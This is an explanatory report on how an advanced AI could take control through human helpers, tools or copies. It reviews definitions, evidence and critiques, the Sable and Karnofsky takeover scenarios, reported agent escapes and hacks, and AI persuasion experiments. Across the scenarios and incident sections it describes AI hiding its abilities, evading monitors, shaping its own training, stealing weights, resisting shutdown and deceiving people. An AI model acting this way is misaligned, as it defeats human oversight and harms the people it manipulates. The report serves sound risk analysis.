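# How an advanced AI could gain control through people, tools or copies of itself

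## What it would mean for an AI to gain control through people, tools or copies

In AI safety, loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing, and recent improvements in AI have revived it. AI systems are software running on computers that people own, and they have no bodies or legal standing. An AI that gained power over people would therefore have to act through people who carry out its aims, software tools that reach other systems, or more copies of itself.

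### A chatbot session, closed and reopened

Suppose someone plans a holiday with a chatbot in the evening, closes the window, and opens a new one the next morning. The evening session was an *instance*, a single run of a model with its own memory and context (the text it has to work from). Closing the window ended that instance but did not change the *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The company runs the same weights for many other people at the same time, and it starts a new instance from them in the morning. If the new instance still has the name of the hotel, it was saved in a note the night before and added to the new context by the *harness*, the program that surrounds the model and supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

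A harness can be as simple as a text box. If it also includes a browser, a command line or a payment account, and lets the model work through many steps in a row, the result is an *agent*, which can book a hotel as well as recommend one. A *persona* is a character that the model displays in conversation, such as a chatty travel adviser with a name and a sense of humour. A page of instructions can recreate much the same character in another instance, or in a rival company's model.

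The word "copy" can therefore mean either a second instance on the company's servers or a second set of weights on someone else's machine. Switching off the company's service stops only the first, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. *Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download, can be run outside the company's servers from the day of release.

### What counts as losing control

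The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with recovery either extremely costly or impossible. In what the report calls active loss of control, the system itself undermines control, for instance by disabling a monitor, concealing its actions or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer meaningfully oversee them. For example, a ministry has moved towards passive loss of control if it lets a model draft every budget and no longer employs anyone who can check the drafts, even if the model has done nothing to undermine the ministry's control.

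People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a sufficiently disruptive AI could make people lose control of their food supply, for example, without controlling anything itself. The definition is so broad that, as they acknowledge, such losses have long been possible. But it does help distinguish an AI escaping its owners' control from people losing control over what happens in the world, which takeover stories tend to merge.

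Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, found no agreement on how bad an event must be to count as loss of control, so they proposed three degrees. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe; their example is human extinction. They used economic impact as a proxy for both axes and left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scheme has no obvious place for a lasting takeover that leaves people alive.

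Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as people having no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Under this definition, even a temporary loss counts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, said that the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face combined a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what developers or users intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The panel does not predict a severe loss. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel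 Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's framing and see a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already exists.

### What people, tools and copies supply

A model can affect the world only through the channels available to it, however well it reasons. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *access*, such as an internet connection, a cloud computing account or conversations with users, from *permissions*, such as authority to run code, move money or open accounts. An agent with broad access and permissions in a data centre could do far more than a customer service chatbot, even though the two may share the same weights.

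People can supply an AI with physical labor, money and legal standing. For example, a person with a passport can pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, which models in tests could not reliably get past, according to Bengio and colleagues. In this report, a *human host* is someone whose actions carry out an AI's aims or keep its persona going, whether or not they know it.

An agent with tools such as a command line and network access can act on machines its developers never thought about. It does not need to persuade anyone, because somebody has already given it permission, usually to save work. Control gained through one route can also help an AI gain control through another. Stix and colleagues, for example, advise planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools and wider permissions.

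Copies give an AI more labour and a better chance of survival. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) roughly estimates the labour. By 2030 the largest AI company may have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working around the clock. However, those copies would run in the company's data centres, and an AI that had left them would have only the machines it could rent or steal.

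Survival depends on *self-replication*, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. *Rogue replication* is self-replication by agents that nobody controls and that buy or seize their own computing power. Neither would by itself produce the *distributed mind* of science fiction, a single mind spread over many bodies or machines. Whether copies of one model would cooperate is a separate question.

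Humans could also use the same means to take control. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with a small group, or a single person, using AI to stage a coup. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and that need spreads power through a society. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, build systems with hidden loyalties, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. From outside, such a coup might look much like an AI takeover. The difference is whether people are using the AI for their own aims or it is using them for its aims. A coup could also turn into a takeover if the plotters relied on systems that only appeared loyal and later seized power from them.

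### Why an AI might seek resources and survival

An AI might seek power even if nobody built it to want power. The classic argument for this, *instrumental convergence*, is that some means are useful for almost any end. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents would converge on sub-goals such as self-preservation because these make them more likely to fulfil their goals later, according to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea in 2012 with five convergent means, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a mundane task such as running a warehouse cannot do it after a shutdown, and more money or computing power would usually help.

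Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent reach its goals, but argues that this does not show the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. A trained model may likewise have many competing dispositions, rather than the single goal assumed in the classic argument. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

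A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent does over hundreds of steps with real tools, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The UN panel's more serious concern is that agents trained by today's methods may form their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. Still, breaking rules to finish a task is far from trying to take control.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of this argument, using a model of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one example, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down for good. Shutdown leaves it in one state for ever, while each room offers several. However the rewards are first assigned, if they are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour entering a room as favour shutting down. In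 this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open and so avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad's best objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, whatever a shuffle would have given it. If shutdown is worth 3 and no other state is worth more than 2, the agent shuts down. Swapping that 3 with the 1 attached to a state in the right-hand room produces a different agent, which goes right. We can learn about real systems by counting shuffles only if training picks goals in a roughly similar way, which the theorem does not address. Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now enter Dreamland. Either that is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, in which case counting states was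 a poor way to predict behavior from the start.

Other critics doubt that the means converge as neatly as Bostrom's list suggests. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests one open model at successive stages of its training, treats the thesis as conditional and cites the argument that agents with different goals may well choose different intermediate strategies. *The Veto Variable*, which defends a version of the thesis, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." That seems about right, since the argument gives a reason to look for self-preservation and resource-seeking in trained models, but only observation can show how strong they are.

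### What the experiments had shown by mid-2025

A model's behaviour in a test can be misread. It may resist shutdown because it has conflicting instructions, one to finish the task and one to allow the shutdown, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued in 2025. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues assessed whether each of 19 studies measured what it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. Three raters scored each study on these criteria for whichever of the eight properties it was relevant to. Any "insufficient" score made a result speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautionary scores made it weakly plausible and mostly good scores made it highly plausible, or implausible to the same degree if the study found against the property. These labels grade the evidence and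 do not estimate a probability.

| Property | Results for / against | Judgement | Range from strict to generous scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting autonomously) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible | Success on coding and technical tasks may not carry over to dangerous ones |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible | No study ran the whole chain under realistic obstacles |
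| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | The behaviour may be mere inconsistency |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | Cooperative subjects in controlled settings |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | Artificial training or prompts; tampering with the reward itself was rare |
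| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | Staged crises that may have prompted role-play |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible | Memorised test material can pass for self-knowledge |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible | Prompts often steered models towards deceiving |

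No study earned the top mark for holding up outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps none ever will, because responsible researchers cannot let a model replicate freely to see what happens. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably tilted the sample towards striking positive results, yet the strongest rating in favour of any property was still only "weakly plausible". They did not cover passive loss of control.

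The evidence for the three routes was uneven. Two studies supported the claim that AI can persuade people, which it would need to do to work through unwilling people. One study supported the claim that AI can replicate itself, and one went against it. Three studies supported the claim that AI can act as an agent, the ability closest to the tool route, but they showed models completing ordinary tasks.

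The review's larger limitation is that it covers only models available up to mid-2025, and at least one of its ratings is now badly out of date. It rates situational awareness weakly implausible, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, all the other ratings in the table would be harder to interpret.

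Uuk and colleagues also judged each property alone, although a takeover would need several at once. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the properties in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 newer models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model near zero on any one scores low overall. The result correlated at 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful objective unnoticed in 400 simulated cases. Some of that agreement is built in, because each simulated scenario combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion from the same list that produced the scores. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios instead of whole-model averages. Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly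 capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attributed to differences in evading the monitor.

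## Two written takeover scenarios and their critics

A takeover scenario combines several abilities in a sequence, so a reader can check whether each step could follow from the one before. Two well-known examples are an argument by Holden Karnofsky, built around a calculation, and a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included in a non-fiction book.

### Karnofsky's count of the copies

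In June 2022 Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes. He leaves motive aside and asks whether AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities could win if people kept building them and they coordinated, "for some weird reason", to overthrow humanity. By winning he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which goes well beyond manipulating or misinforming people.

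Earlier arguments, such as Nick Bostrom's, relied on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Karnofsky thinks AIs with ordinary human ability would be enough, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a single model, finished around 2036, that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it, so as soon as training ends, its developer has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

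He used two estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, 10³⁰ operations to train such a model and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one instance. The computing power used for training could therefore run one instance for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million instances for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

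Both inputs date from 2022 and are very uncertain. A tenfold change in either one changes the answer tenfold:

| Case | Operations to train | Operations per second for one instance | Instances running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Training takes a tenth as much | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| Training takes ten times as much | 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
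| Running takes a tenth as much | 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |
| Running takes ten times as much | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Smaller training run, costlier instances | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Larger training run, cheaper instances | 10³¹ | 10¹³ | 32 billion |

The lowest figure, three million AIs, is still larger than the US armed forces, but it would not rival humanity in numbers. The AIs would first have to multiply, by earning money to rent more hardware or by finding ways to run on less. The low figure is plausible because Karnofsky assumes that running each AI takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training uses ten times the compute she centrally estimates would be available in 2036. He points out that using her central assumptions throughout would raise the total, since the model would then arrive later.

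If the developer instead trained the model in three months, the machines used for training could run four times as many instances at once, about 1.3 billion. The calculation leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which limit how many instances a data centre can run.

Davidson and colleagues' 2025 estimate suggests that the hardware could arrive early. They put the largest AI company's computing power in 2030 at 10²³ operations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁰ a year, which is three times Karnofsky's figure for training. At his figure for running one instance, that company could run a billion at once. The figure for running an instance is the weaker input, since Davidson and colleagues' range for the human brain still spans a factor of 10,000.

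### From a large workforce to control

All these instances would start out on someone else's servers. Karnofsky accepts that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the hardware. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run machines safely. They might use deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit people who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or the AIs might exploit security holes so that a company's server farm appeared to be doing its normal work.

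He thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computing power would not remove the danger. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to argue that, with so much other hardware around, one AI could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit helpers and grow. This scenario is a version of rogue replication.

Karnofsky asks readers who doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too, and that people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

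Karnofsky has a weaker answer to the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems might hold each other in check. He replies that this would not help if the AIs coordinated across company lines, but he assumes from the start that they would. He suggests that they could email each other, which explains how they might communicate but not why instances working for rival owners would take the same side. If they took different sides, many of the 317 million could be working for the defenders.

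### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part II tells the story of one such AI. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, a model with long-term memory that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic has it work on hard mathematics for 16 hours, using 200,000 GPUs (the processors that run AI models).

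Within an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer detect dangerous thoughts. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. While solving easier problems, it repeats certain thoughts so that Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce them. After that training, later instances of Sable carry the same plan.

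Galvanic releases Sable to large companies, and the instances on their networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and start a secret instance on 2,000 GPUs obtained through some mix of theft, fraud and blackmail. Sable wants to improve itself but fears that further training would alter its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a forthcoming smaller model, Sable-mini, with a version it designed. Once the public is using Sable-mini, its instances befriend isolated people, run scams and take remote jobs, using generated video to pass the interviews. Sable also sabotages rival AI developers, though it cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection.

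Sable treats those rivals as a threat and causes a pandemic through people who do not understand what they are helping with. Sable-mini then designs the treatments. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead, and workers are so scarce that nobody resists automation anymore. As more people die, robots replace them. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand its own workings, redesigns itself into a superintelligence and uses up the Earth for energy and materials.

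AI in Context, a video project of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* and explained its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, Sable is closer to existing models. It reasons in words, runs in many separate copies and retrains its own weights. The producers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough.

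By late 2026, AI agents had done some of what the story describes. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #78* (2026) that internal models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked companies. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks in *AISN #79* (2026), OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their attack on Hugging Face. In a UK government safety evaluation, a Claude agent invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Sourbut treats breaking into and out of computer systems as things AI has already done, but as of October he still classed full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside as hypothetical.

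| Step in the story | Route | Ability it assumes | Shown by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves hard mathematics while hiding its plans | None yet | Exceptional reasoning in a form monitors cannot read | Partly. AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical results; AI in Context lists reasoning in raw numbers as absent from the leading models |
| Shapes its own training | Tools | Predicting and steering how training will change it | Only crudely; the book itself cites a simpler attempt by Claude in 2024 |
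| Coordinates across customers' networks | Copies | Instances that recognise each other and share a plan | Partly; OpenAI's agents cooperated, but not across many customers |
| Steals its weights and runs in secret | Tools and copies | Escape, and a lasting supply of computing power | No; Sourbut calls full escape hypothetical |
| Replaces Sable-mini's weights | Tools and copies | Infiltrating its developer and designing another model | No |
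| Befriends, deceives and employs people | People | Long-term persuasion and convincing false identities | Partly; agents have posed as people |
| Sabotages rival developers | Tools and people | Months of undetected interference | No |
| Causes a pandemic and becomes indispensable | People and tools | Advanced science, carried out through unwitting helpers | No |
| Redesigns itself as a superintelligence | None | Complete understanding of its own workings | No |

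AI had therefore shown parts of the early steps, though in separate incidents involving different models. The largest gap is escape with the weights, because almost everything later in the story depends on an instance that Galvanic does not know about. Weak security may make that gap smaller than it looks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that people the AI researcher Paul Christiano called "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached internal messages or shared code, and Christiano thinks they could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. But taking code is easier than removing a huge file of weights and finding somewhere to run the model.

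### Where the plans could fail

An obvious objection is that people could cut the power to the data centres. In both scenarios the AI hides until a shutdown would be impractical. Sable's secret instance needs only a hundredth of the GPUs used in its first overnight run, which helps it stay hidden. Later, every GPU in the world is running Sable-mini to treat the sick, so people would die if it were switched off. But Sable also needs living workers until robots can run the power stations and factories. The objection is therefore strongest early on, while a shutdown is still practical, but only if people notice that something is wrong and agree to act.

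*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) is mainly a criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills humanity by 2030. Kaveh, who has a background in physics, accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks the physical steps of a takeover are harder than the computer science. He objects that takeover stories spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on human extinction. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that somebody would probably notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

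The objection only partly applies to Sable, which takes about three years and mostly uses laboratories, factories and workers that already exist. It applies fully to the last chapter, where tiny factories may double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become almost 17 million in a day. But people have lost control well before then, so even if Kaveh is right about that chapter, the story could still end in a takeover without extinction.

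Defenders would have AI as well, but the story has only one AI as capable as Sable, a choice the book's website attributes partly to realism. Sable's lead comes from its unusual ability to think better across more machines, which looks like a plot device for getting one model far ahead overnight. AI in Context dropped that ability, but its version runs into Karnofsky's problem. A single mind spread over 200,000 GPUs does not have to persuade itself to cooperate, but many separate copies might disagree, so this version relies on the doubtful assumption that they would work together.

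A long plan can also fail at any step, so detailed stories are less likely than they feel. But a failed attempt doesn't necessarily end the danger. Karnofsky expected AI systems to cause scattered incidents that wouldn't lead the world to stop using AI, and 2026 has fit that description so far. If people respond to each incident by fixing one vulnerability, a later and more capable model can try another way.

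### When "some path exists" is a good answer

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the story's coda that only its ending is a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. You cannot foresee its moves, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call," as SuperSummary quotes them. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that Sable has many options and that the story follows an arbitrary one. *Resources for Part II* warns against becoming fixated on a single narrative. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they chose an especially slow and understandable version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence.

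The authors are more confident than many of their colleagues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that he once asked Yudkowsky's institute why he should fund it rather than other safety groups. It answered "moral clarity", whereas most people in AI safety, Alexander included, are uncertain and confused. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also regards the premises as open.

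Their reply works against an objection that blocks only one route. In the story, Sable might steal its weights with the help of a corporate spy, through a software flaw or by hiding data in ordinary file transfers. If Galvanic inspected every transfer, Sable could still try the other two, so showing that one method would fail doesn't show that Sable would not escape.

The reply fails when every route depends on the same thing. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to steal its weights, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 83%. If all five also require the AI to go unnoticed for months, and the chance of that is 20%, the overall chance drops to 17%. No number of extra methods could raise it above 20%. These numbers are invented, but the structure matches the scenarios, in which every route requires secrecy, usable hardware and some way of acting in the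 physical world. Answering a doubt about any of these requirements takes an argument about that requirement rather than more stories.

The chess comparison has the same weakness. Stockfish has a long record of winning, but it starts those games with as many pieces as its opponent. With only a king, it could not win however well it played. Critics and authors disagree mainly about the resources an AI would start with.

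### Christiano's warning and the case for bottlenecks

In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, a board member of a leading AI company who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and "call the shots", so that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026).

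A week later, Christiano gave a shorter-range estimate in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press on at full speed. This is more a rough judgement than a precise forecast. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give the chance that superintelligence takes over, because the 10% allows for a slowdown and the one-in-three assumes none.

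Christiano's scenario has much in common with both of the older ones. As Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and escapes. Billions of copies then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano has mainly changed his view of how soon it could happen. One reason he gives is that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, as Constantin reported. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He admits that few people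 share this view.

The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation founded on a different outlook. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is better understood as a technology like electricity than as something like a separate species. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

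In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the assumption that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. They also call for making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

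The bottlenecks the critics describe would not slow every takeover equally. Regulations, professional norms and cautious managers hold back people who need permission, but not an agent that breaks into a server. Slow adoption would still keep AI out of many factories, armies and ministries, leaving it with less to seize. That weakens Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems are spread throughout the economy and waiting for a chance to take over. It weakens Christiano's much less, because his starts inside an AI company, where the models already have hardware and access to code.

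Kapoor and colleagues disagree more sharply with Christiano about whether AI can soon automate AI research, which he fears could produce superintelligence within a year. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. Christiano's evidence comes from mathematical proofs, which are checkable, so it covers the kind of task where they already expect AI to succeed. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, a rapid path to superintelligence will be harder to dismiss, but that result alone will not show whether AI could also overcome the people and institutions in its way.

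## Experiments in which models persuaded, deceived or threatened people

Karnofsky's AIs recruit people to rent servers for them, and Sable befriends lonely people and talks its way into jobs. Both stories assume that a model can get people to act through words alone. In an early attempt to test this without an AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky played two "AI-box" games in 2002. He took the part of an AI confined to a computer, and another person played its guard. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the guard only had to keep refusing to let the AI out. Both guards had said beforehand that nothing would persuade them to release it, but both did. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

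The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. A guard may have given in to a good argument or to pressure, or may have let Yudkowsky win so that people would take AI risk more seriously. The guards were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and five games are too few to estimate a success rate. At most, the games suggest that people who are sure they would refuse can be wrong.

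### Changing political opinions

Later experiments used real models, thousands of people and control groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model argued for the statement in the treatment group, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

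The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

In these trials, giving the model personal information added only about 0.4 points, despite a common fear that an AI could study someone and find exactly the right words for that person. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider evidence on psychological tailoring as mixed, citing one study that found a clear benefit and another that found only a small one.

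Choosing among draft replies helped more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and it picked the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so an AI would not need a data centre to be persuasive.

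Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o argued this way, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

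False claims do not seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed, and that about 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

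### Models against professional persuaders

An overlapping team then compared models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 people for four experiments. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. In the three experiments on political opinions, the models beat every group of human persuaders:

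| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of 1,154 online workers | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
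| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Whether people felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

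An AI posing as a person would have to give up much of its advantage in speed, because nobody can type 300 words in a second. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and many copies of it could work at once.

The team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is unlikely to make someone a loyal follower, though it may be enough to get their signature that day.

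### Persuasion in everyday settings

The participants in these trials were paid to have the conversation, whereas in ordinary life people can ignore a message or close the chat. A University of Zurich team tested persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

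From November 2024 to March 2025, the team replied to posts with AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. For each post, a model wrote 16 drafts, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of AI replies based only on the post won a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. The rate was 18% when the model also had a profile of the poster, inferred from earlier posts, and 9% for a model trained to imitate successful comments on the forum.

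That gap probably exaggerates the models' advantage. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that were later deleted. The comparison was also not controlled, since people on the forum chose which posts to answer and may have put little effort into many replies. The posters had also asked for someone to change their minds.

Some of the success may also have come from lying about who was speaking. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The experimenters did not compare these claims with honest versions, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. According to the experimenters' summary, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

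The researchers did not get the users' consent, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). People designed the experiment and approved each comment, so the deception was partly human.

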